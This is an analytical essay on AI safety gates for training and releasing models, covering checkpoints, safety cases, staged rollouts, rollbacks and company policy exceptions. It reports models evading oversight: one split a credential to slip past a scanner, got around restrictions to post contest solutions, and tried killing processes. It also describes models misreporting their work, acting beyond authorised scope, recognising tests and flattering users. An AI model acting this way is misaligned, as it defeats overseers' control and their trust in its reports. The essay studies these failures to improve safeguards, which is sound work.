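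A deeper problem is that the company bears nearly all of D, while much of H falls on other people. In the earlier example, a hard block became the best design once the harm was about 15 times as bad as a false block. A company that counts only a tenth of the harm, because outsiders suffer the rest, would not choose the hard block until the harm was about 153 times as bad. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, says OpenAI wrongly starts by assuming that its RL must go ahead, then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a company should do RL only if it can guarantee that the RL won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that any difficulty in giving that guarantee is the company's problem.

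Heelan's standard would amount to a hard block on most frontier RL, since no one can guarantee that a complicated system will never fail. thezvi would accept some expected damage if the company can easily pay for it and does, but he treats potentially catastrophic or unlimited damage differently. That distinction fits the rule better than either extreme, because compensation can make a company take full account of a moderate harm, but not a harm larger than the company is worth.

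### Harm before release and gates at checkpoints

OpenAI's older framework largely reflected the common view that a model becomes dangerous at release. It required safeguards before release for models at its "High" level of capability. It also required safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, but only for models at the higher "Critical" level.

The incidents of 2026 showed why a gate at release is too late. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared while a few staff were using a model built for long tasks. Existing tests had not caught these failures, so the company paused access, built new tests and safeguards based on them, and then restored limited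 access.

In August OpenAI therefore began requiring its new monitoring for all RL training and tests with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, a predecessor of Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring during research because it is less certain then that the model is aligned.

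A run also needs gates partway through, because a model can gain capabilities during RL that it lacked at the start. The safety case describes the model the team expected, and at each checkpoint the team can compare that description with the model it actually has. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three policies, found that developers typically planned evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment.

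The arithmetic for the interval between these gates resembles that for testing a protective device. Suppose a dangerous ability is equally likely to appear at any time in a 100-day run. A single check at the end finds it 50 days late on average. A check every ten days finds it five days late if the test never misses. If each test has a 50% chance of missing the ability, the average delay rises to about 15 days. The formula for an interval of T days and a chance m of missing is

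T/2 + T·m/(1−m)

This ignores the end of the run, and it holds only if the misses are independent. If the model can recognise the test and behave well during it, every check may miss for the same reason, and more frequent checks won't help. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block the run. This helps show whether the other checks are reliable, and it is probably one of the more useful checks.

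Testing a checkpoint requires running it, which is itself a launch. OpenAI's guidelines allow researchers to test its defences with checkpoints from frontier runs only after a safety analysis. The order matters because the test is meant to show which defences the model can get past.

It is less clear whether the run should pause during the review. In pretraining, the first and longest stage for many models, a model learns to predict text and takes no actions. The team can continue the run while others examine a saved copy, and if they decide to stop, they lose only the computing done during the review. In RL the model takes actions, so it could do harm on each extra day of training. Pausing is safer there, unless the environment is restrictive enough to contain any harmful behavior the reviewers might find.

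Gates can also depend on capability instead of time. In November OpenAI proposed that companies should have to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed threshold. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that these scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become dangerous without triggering a gate based on perplexity alone, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests.

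Returning to an earlier checkpoint may not remove all of a misaligned model's influence, because the company may have already used the model to write training data for other models or to grade their answers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the September guidelines require training teams to be able to identify all such uses easily, so that they can remove the model's influence where necessary. Without a record of these uses, the company could delete the bad checkpoint and still pass on its behaviour to other models.

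### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Much less is public about how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decides whether to delay or stop a run. In August it told reporters that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios added that neither company was stopping development.

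Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that the company said the decision was independent of any safety incident. The delay could show a gate working as it should, by stopping a launch before anything goes wrong, or it could be an ordinary change of plan. There is no way to tell which without a published reason for the delay or a condition for ending it.

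The six-week delay was longer than either of OpenAI's pauses, but it may well have removed less of the immediate risk. A model in pretraining takes no actions, so delaying it mostly postpones the dangers of later stages. OpenAI paused RL, where the model was already acting.

*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a passage from Google DeepMind's policy that says one or more of the company's governance councils review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. This is an escalated decision, because a council gives the approval instead of the team. But the passage doesn't say that training has to stop while the council deliberates. If training can continue, the threshold alerts people to a problem without blocking anything.

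In METR's comparison, all three policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient, though companies have since changed some of their commitments to pause. These conditions are all less specific than OpenAI's 30-minute rule. But OpenAI's rules are detailed partly because it had the most public failures to explain, so the length of a company's rules is a poor measure of how careful it is.

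### The dispute over safety cases

OpenAI's gate depends heavily on the safety case, and critics doubt that anyone can yet write one good enough for a frontier model. Control Room can check that a job has an approved safety case but not that its argument is sound.

OpenAI accepts part of the criticism, saying that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers in York who want to rethink the foundations of the method for AI, called the debate about it "nascent". Anthropic described the examples it published in 2024 as sketches of an argument's structure. It said that a full case could run to hundreds of pages and that a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible.

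Anthropic hoped that a safety case could ideally set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Experience alone can't establish that limit. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 ends in catastrophe, a company would need about 3,000 runs in a row without one. No company has done nearly that many frontier runs, and models change so much that old runs are weak evidence about new ones. The limit would have to come from an understanding of how the model works, which companies lack.

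thezvi worries about safety cases that list risks one by one. He doesn't spell out the objection, but it is presumably that the most dangerous risk may be one that nobody thought to list. He would also count it as an incident when a model attempts something forbidden and fails, or gives up for tactical reasons. If a company counts only the attempts that succeed, its safety case will look better than its model deserves. Even if OpenAI followed all its guidelines, he doesn't think the result would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

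David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, blames the culture among the people who write and read such documents rather than a missing rule. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises his essay, which argues that the company hurries from launch to launch with too little room for care, and that AI companies need the kind of redundancy found in nuclear plants and busy airports. Challenger's launch papers, which left out the O-ring problem, are a good example of what he fears. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

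Supporters of safety cases can accept most of this and still want them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the modest principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Without a written argument, even a weak one, developers usually rely on an unwritten one that nobody can check. Anthropic likewise asked for a clear argument that others could check, not for certainty. thezvi thinks fully carrying out OpenAI's guidelines would put the industry "miles ahead of where we are today".

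If a team can't make a safety case for why its model won't escape, that is a strong reason to stop the run, but a persuasive case is only a weak reason to go ahead. A gate can therefore require both a safety case and conditions that don't depend on it, such as having no live internet access. Those conditions still limit the harm if the case turns out to be wrong.

Outside checks could make the arguments stronger. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its safeguards for training and internal use alongside its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Apollo's part. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims:

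- Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are specific enough to refute, which is an improvement on a general assurance that a model is aligned. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

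The assessors may also be too slow to affect the runs they study. OpenAI had a candidate to succeed Astra ready within a month of Astra's launch, so it could easily make several more decisions to train before a four-month assessment ends. The findings would then mainly help with later runs. The assessment could serve as a gate only if the company waited for it, and none of the published rules require OpenAI to wait.

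## Gates before a model update is released

A newly trained model, or a changed version of one already in use, has to pass another gate before it reaches users. Most updates are much smaller than a new model. A developer may change a few lines of a system prompt, tighten a safeguard or adjust the model's tone many times a year. The gate has to be quick enough for routine use and still catch the rare harmful change.

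### Six steps to a full release

The first step in the gate should be to classify the change, because a corrected spelling mistake in a system prompt doesn't need the same tests as new weights. The class should depend on what the change could do and how many people it reaches, not on its length. Someone outside the release team should confirm the class, since the team saves time when a change is classed as minor.

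The developer then runs fixed tests, with the same limits for every update in that class. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model respects warnings, whether it deceives users during coding work, and how it behaves when its search tool is broken. Next, expert testers try the model and look for faults that no existing test covers. The developer then releases the update to a small share of users and widens the release in stages, keeping the previous version ready to restore throughout.

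| Step | Results that should block | Results that should warn |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the change | Nobody outside the team has confirmed the class | The change is small but reaches every user |
| Run fixed tests | A safety test fails, crashes or is missing | A quality score drops slightly |
| Collect testers' judgements | A tester can reproduce a harmful behaviour, or several testers are uneasy and nobody knows why | One tester dislikes the style |
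| Release to a small share | The update has seriously harmed someone, or serious complaints exceed the limit | Users like the update less |
| Widen | The stage has not run for its full time | Minor complaints increase |
| Keep a rollback ready | Nobody has shown that the rollback works | The rollback is slower than planned |

A blocking result should stop the release however good the other results are. Without that rule, a team tends to weigh all the results together and can release a dangerous update because it is popular.

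### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed a review that already had most of the steps above.

OpenAI's fixed tests generally produced good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. Only the safety tests could block a launch, and they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (making things up), but mainly to track its progress, so these results were closer to advisories.

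Expert testers then tried the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off and some worried about its tone, but none named sycophancy as the problem. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both as part of the reward in training and as one of the measures in the user trial. Rewarding a thumbs-up tends to favour agreeable answers, and if a model learns to win approval, a test that measures approval will probably make it look better than it is. The alarms at Buncefield had a similar weakness because they shared a gauge.

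The testers' remarks were vague, and testers probably find many harmless updates slightly odd. But delaying a personality change does little harm. If releasing a bad update is ten times as harmful as delaying a good one for a week, holding the update is better whenever the chance of a real problem is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Experts' unease could easily justify an estimate that high, at least until someone has found out what bothers them.

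OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Thursday and finished on Friday. It monitored the update for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. At that scale, a fault that harmed one user in 10,000 would harm 50,000 people in a week. OpenAI has not said how many people the update harmed.

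Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and users liked the update. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. The promise to block launches addresses the mistake most directly, but OpenAI didn't say who would decide whether an impression was serious enough. If the people who want the launch decide, the testers' objection is still only a warning they can override.

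### Grok's system prompt and CrowdStrike's data file

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 someone changed its system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. The next day, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review of prompt changes.

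The review was a rule that staff could get around. With a hard interlock, the servers would have rejected any prompt without proof of a review. xAI promised to add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without a review, to publish Grok's prompts, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. The checks could prevent a repeat if software enforces them, while publication and monitoring only help people notice a bad change sooner. xAI's statement did not explain how the person who changed the prompt had avoided the review, so outsiders can't judge whether xAI closed that route.

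Two months later, Grok repeated extremist views from users' posts. xAI traced this to an update to other code that fed into the bot. The update was live for 16 hours. A gate on changes to the system prompt doesn't help much if other changes can alter the bot's instructions without passing through it.

CrowdStrike's accident is the clearest example of a release without stages, although the company makes software that protects companies' computers, not chatbots. The software had two kinds of update. New versions of the program itself went out gradually, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Data files that helped the program recognise new attacks went to everyone at once, after an automatic validator had checked them.

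On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's validator passed a faulty data file. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the file relied on 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had never needed the last value, so neither the tests nor months of normal use had exposed the mismatch. When the new file made the program look for the missing value, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then.

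CrowdStrike corrected the validator and made the program check the length of its list before reading from it. It also began releasing data files in stages, gave customers more control over when they received them, and hired outside reviewers. The staged release is probably the most valuable change, because it works even when nobody has foreseen the error. If 1% of those computers had received the file first, about 85,000 would have crashed. Since they crashed almost immediately, a first stage of an hour would have been long enough to stop the release before the file reached the rest.

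OpenAI had expected its update to be fairly subtle, the Grok change was an edit to a prompt, and CrowdStrike's file contained only data. None of these three changes was a new model or program, so a gate that classifies changes by size would have given all three a light review.

### How much a small first group can reveal

Most faults in AI models are harder to notice than a computer crash. An update that harms one user in 10,000 would harm about 10 people in a first group of 100,000, and about 10,000 people in a full release to 100 million. Releasing to the smaller group first can spare almost all of them, but only if someone notices the fault before the release widens.

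Some of the people harmed won't realise it, and others won't report it. The table assumes that one in ten does.

| Users with the update | People harmed | Reports expected | Chance of no report at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 30 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | Practically zero |

With a first group of 100,000 users, the developer has more than a one-in-three chance of receiving no reports. If a group of n users sends no reports, the developer can be 95% confident only that the reporting rate is below about 3/n. For 100,000 users, that is one report per 33,000 people. If one in ten harmed people reports the harm, the update could still be harming one user in 3,300, or 30,000 people after a full release.

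The reports also have to stand out from ordinary complaints. Suppose one user in 10,000 makes a serious complaint each week whatever the version. The first group of 100,000 users would produce about 10 complaints, give or take three, so one more caused by the fault would go unnoticed. Among 10 million users, the fault would add 100 complaints to about 1,000, an increase of roughly three times the normal variation. By then it would have harmed about 1,000 people. For rare but severe harms, it is therefore better to have someone read each serious complaint than to wait for the total to rise.

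Each stage of a release also has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. A crash shows up in seconds, but a lonely person might take weeks to become dependent on a flattering chatbot. OpenAI went from a small trial to a full release of the GPT-4o update in about two days and did most of its monitoring afterwards, so its stages did little to limit the harm.

The choice of who gets the update first also matters. Volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, who may not notice that an update harms people in a mental health crisis. A random sample is better for finding such faults, but it is a poor choice for dangerous capabilities because a single attacker in it could do great damage. For those capabilities, developers can widen access according to how much they trust users. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, OpenAI planned to relax its refusals of cybersecurity requests only for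 a small group it had approved separately, according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. In Wall Street Journal passages quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra because it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse at staying within its authorised scope, pressing ahead without the user's permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

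The model was also less "lazy" than its predecessors, meaning that it kept working when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions. A persistent model is more useful, but it is also more likely to try to get around a missing permission.

Public evidence suggests that people stopped the release by judgement, though they drew much of their evidence from fixed tests. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI published no number for the bar. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her saying "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. Applying a fixed limit involves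 no trade-off, since the model either passes or fails. The Journal also reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. An unpublished limit could still have played a part.

For cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI has a written threshold. It defines a model as Critical if, given suitable tools and access, the model can discover new security flaws by itself and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems. Reaching that level triggers stronger safeguards. Applying the definition takes some judgement, because "many" and "well-protected" are not numbers, but outsiders can at least argue about whether a model meets it.

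The next release makes it look unlikely that OpenAI has a simple rule against releasing a model that has gotten worse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as thezvi quotes it, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI still released the model, although this is also a kind of dishonesty. Perhaps the decline was smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's, or perhaps the company thought its safeguards made up for it. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept the same standard.

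Blocking an update for any decline in its test results would be a poor rule. If an update is exactly as safe as the previous version, chance alone will make it look worse on about half of the tests, so with ten independent tests the rule would block it 99.9% of the time. The rule therefore needs to allow a small decline, but if that decline is measured against the previous version, the model can get gradually worse. For example, if each update may be two percentage points more deceptive than the last, five updates can add ten points. It is safer to measure every update against the same fixed reference.

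Fixed limits also become less reliable if models learn to recognise tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi argues that similar scores on such tests therefore mean developers are losing ground. He may be right, although developers can partly correct for this by adding tests based on real use.

The best arrangement is probably to use both limits and judgement, with a failed limit always blocking the update and experienced testers still able to hold back one that passes. OpenAI used its judgement to overrule a warning about the GPT-4o update and to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A limit on deception would make decisions like the second depend less on who makes them.

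Thezvi thought that withholding GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic in a strong position with its newest model, but OpenAI's loss was limited. The company kept the base model and planned to train it further, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks after the announcement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the new Astra model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the normal course of business, which is how a working gate should look. This case doesn't show what the company would do if withholding a model meant a year's delay.

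### From research to staff to the public

OpenAI conducts a safety review before its employees start using a model and another before public release. According to the account OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, the review considers the model and its safeguards together and assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. The company also measures how well its monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions.

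It is less clear who can refuse a release. According to the account, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions and the Safety Advisory Group "may" review them, which leaves open whether the group sees every case. If OpenAI's leaders can still reject the group's advice, the reviews are hard blocks for the team that built the model, but those leaders can override them.

Internal use of a model can be as dangerous as public release, even though it involves fewer people, like the first group in a staged release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. A few hundred employees could therefore expose the company to more harm than a million people using the model for low-risk tasks such as finding recipes. The review before internal use should be about as strict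 as the one before public release, but it should cover different hazards, such as leaks of confidential data.

A limited internal release can reveal faults that tests miss, as OpenAI found with the long-running model it described in July. In one task, a scanner blocked the model when it tried to use a login credential to recover other systems' private solutions. The model then split the credential into two pieces and rejoined them later, which kept the scanner from detecting it. Each step might look harmless in a test of single actions.

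Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it could run. If OpenAI rated this case as low severity only because the command failed, the replay makes the safeguards look better than they were.

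Replaying old failures is a sensible blocking test because a known fault should not return, but it provides less evidence about new faults. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi accepts that limited release can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but says that those who only patch each fault are "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI found that improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents also made it safer in use, which is some evidence against his worry. A developer could check whether fixes carry over to other faults by training on half of the incidents and testing on the other half.

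### Why a rollback needs fewer checks

The earlier version has already passed the gate, and millions of people have used it, so its faults are mostly known. If the new version is harming 10,000 people a day, it will harm another 2,500 during a six-hour review of the rollback. If the rollback turns out to be a mistake, users usually go without some improvements for a few days.

One person on duty should be able to order a rollback without anyone else's approval. The gate needs to check only that the target version passed before, still works with the rest of the system, and doesn't reopen a serious vulnerability. The last check matters when the update repaired a safeguard, because attackers may know about the old flaw and a rollback would expose it again. In that case the developer may have to switch off the affected feature instead.

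The developer should rehearse the rollback before the launch, because it can be slow. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, partly to keep its service stable, and changed the system prompt as a stopgap. The new prompt was itself a model update by the definitions used here, and OpenAI wrote it in a hurry for hundreds of millions of people. It was faster to install than the old version but less tested. OpenAI might not have needed the stopgap if the old version had still been running on spare computers.

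A rollback also has to work when the update has broken things, so it should not depend on anything the update could disable. After CrowdStrike withdrew its file, many crashed computers couldn't start up properly to receive the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand.

Someone also has to decide to roll a release back. Mint reports that when an OpenAI model in training reached a public chatbot in September 2026, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that covers research, so it is of limited help for public releases. Ifeng's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports only that OpenAI says its public services already have ways to take a model down in an emergency. A developer can speed up the decision by setting conditions for an automatic rollback before the launch, such as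 a given rise in serious complaints.

Even a fast rollback can't undo what people have already seen or done. During one internal test, OpenAI's long-running model got around its restrictions and posted its solution to a public contest on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it and used the method in their own entries.

### An urgent fix that has not passed every test

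Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in a model to get its help breaking into companies. Engineers have a fix that seems to work, but the full set of tests takes four days. If the latest update introduced the flaw, rolling it back solves the problem. If every earlier version has the flaw too, the developer must wait for the tests, release the fix early, or switch off some or all of the service.

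How much to test a fix before release depends on the harm from waiting and the harm a faulty fix could do. In an invented example, attackers do 5 units of harm a day, and the fix has a 5% chance of a serious fault that would do 100 units of harm. Quick tests take half a day and catch 80% of such faults, while the full tests catch them all.

| Choice | Harm while waiting | Expected harm from the fix | Total |
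|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Release after the quick tests | 2.5 | 1 | **3.5** |
| Release after all the tests | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Running the quick tests and then releasing is the best choice here. Waiting for the full tests would be better only if the attackers were doing less than about 0.3 units of harm a day. The developer should also consider switching off the affected feature during the four days, which is often safer than either version if users can manage without it.

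When an update fixes a security hole, its release should still be blocked until quick tests show that the fix closes the hole, that it doesn't weaken other safeguards, and that the developer can undo it. Slower tests, such as whether the model has become less helpful, can wait until after the release. The developer should still release the fix in stages, but over hours instead of days, because attackers will look for users who don't have it yet. CrowdStrike released a faulty update without stages in July 2024, and it crashed millions of Windows computers.

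Releasing a fix before it has passed every test requires a waiver, which someone outside the team should grant in writing for that fix only. The remaining tests then run after the release. If the waiver expires before the fix has passed them, it is better to leave the fix in place and block the team's next ordinary release until it has. The usual remedy for an expired waiver is to restore the original block, but if that meant removing the fix, it would bring back the flaw.

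That also gives the team a reason not to use the emergency path for convenience. Suppose a team makes 50 releases a year, and two are real emergencies. If it also calls one in ten of the others urgent, false emergencies outnumber real ones by more than two to one. The approver learns that most urgent requests can wait but that approving them seldom causes trouble, and starts to approve them by habit. Nobody has much reason to speed up the ordinary path, because anyone in a hurry can avoid it. An administrator's exemption can become an emergency path in the same way, even if nobody calls it one.

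CrowdStrike designed its fast path for routine use. It needed to respond quickly to new attacks, so it let data files skip the stages it required for new versions of the program. Most of those files caused no trouble, which made the next one look safe.

A developer can detect overuse of the emergency path by counting the releases that go through it. If more than, say, one release in 20 does, someone outside the team should find out why. If the ordinary gate is too slow for small changes, the developer should add a faster track for changes that can do little harm, with its own tests and stages, so that people don't have to declare an emergency to correct a spelling mistake.

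## Exceptions in AI companies' own rules, and who outside can refuse a launch

A company can pass its own safety gate without overriding anything. If its policy forbids releasing a model above some danger threshold, it can move the threshold, replace the test or rewrite the policy, much as the release team in the earlier pipeline example raised its own limit. Such a change may be an honest correction, but much depends on when the company makes it and whether anyone outside its management could have refused it.

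### Moving the threshold, the test or the policy

The leading AI companies built their policies on if-then commitments, which a Carnegie Endowment primer explains. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the company must delay it until specified safeguards are in place.

In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that could help novices build weapons. Opus 4 was the first model it held to that standard. The old version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control from the threats it covered, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the main danger from such models is that many people get unguarded access, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the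 model's refusals than through theft. That reason may well be sound, but because the change came so close to the launch, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic corrected the standard or adjusted it so the model would meet it.

Anthropic has also changed its tests. According to its own history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In the same revision, it replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from the threshold.

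In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this argument unpersuasive. A similar category, "harmful manipulation", appeared in May 2026 in the framework OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, probably because the EU's code of practice names that risk. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand, so the category still doesn't work as a launch gate.

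The largest change was to a policy itself, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The 2025 version still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and uncomfortably subjective. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which dropped the unconditional pledge. The two events may be unrelated, and Anthropic did publish a report on the model's sabotage risk, which its policy would have required only above the threshold.

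### What the three policies require now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The strictest requirements are in the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Anthropic applies that term if the model could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

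- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

The most likely situation is probably a third one, a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive. The policy does not require a delay in that case, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" one.

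The definition of a highly capable model has also changed. In July Anthropic decided that its research threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI has made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It had already reworded this threshold in April, and it reworded the one for novel biological and chemical weapons in May. Anthropic says the research threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has been hard to put into practice.

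At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision to launch, after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. The framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 also lets it lower its own requirements in a high-risk area if another developer releases a system with high-risk capabilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

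Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. No finished rewrite seems to have appeared by early December, so the exception presumably still applies.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, leaves the decision to unnamed internal governance bodies, which must find a safety case adequate before general release. In an earlier version, from February 2025, the company warned that it might adopt the measures only if other developers adopted similar ones.

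| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | Internal governance bodies |
| Who else can refuse | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case depends heavily on rivals | The board's Safety and Security Committee | No one named outside the company |
| What it publishes about risk | A report every three to six months, and an analysis of any significantly more capable release | A report on each major model | Reports on its models; it aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
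| Who approves a change of policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | Management, with committee oversight | Not specified |
| When it must publish a change | By the day it takes effect | Within 30 days afterwards | Within 30 days afterwards, under California law |

With 30 days to publish, a company could loosen a threshold on Monday, launch on Tuesday and disclose the change a month later. Anthropic's rule is better, although same-day publication still leaves critics no time to object.

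Anthropic's exception for rivals comes closer to meeting the earlier conditions for a sound override than OpenAI's does. If the comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, people other than the two executives must approve the decision, and the published report must analyse the competition. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the comparison played a major part. OpenAI's exception requires a public announcement and some remaining protection, but the same management decides, and it has no expiry date.

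### Rules that bend and rules that hold

Defenders of flexible rules point out that early thresholds are often wrong. In 2023 Anthropic made a model's ability to copy itself and survive on other computers a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later it concluded that the level it had chosen did not call for them. It had also promised to test with a sixfold safety margin, measured in computing power, but then found that nobody could estimate that margin reliably. A company bound to either rule would have put effort into the wrong problem.

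Their other argument is about competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His job gives him a stake in the answer, but he also argues for slowing down.

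Suppose, for illustration, that three companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe with their next model. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.9%. If one company pauses and the other two become no more dangerous, the chance falls to 4.0%. The argument about competition therefore works only if the pause makes the other two more dangerous.

| Situation | Risk at which each rival cancels the benefit of the pause |
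|---|---|
| Two rivals, all models at 2% | 3% |
| Nine rivals, all models at 2% | 2.2% |
| Two rivals at 2%, the pausing company's model at 10% | 7% |

The argument is strong in a crowded field of similar models, where a small effect on rivals is enough to cancel the benefit. It is weakest when a company's own model is unusually dangerous, which is when a gate matters most. An exception based on rivals should therefore not apply to a model more dangerous than any of theirs.

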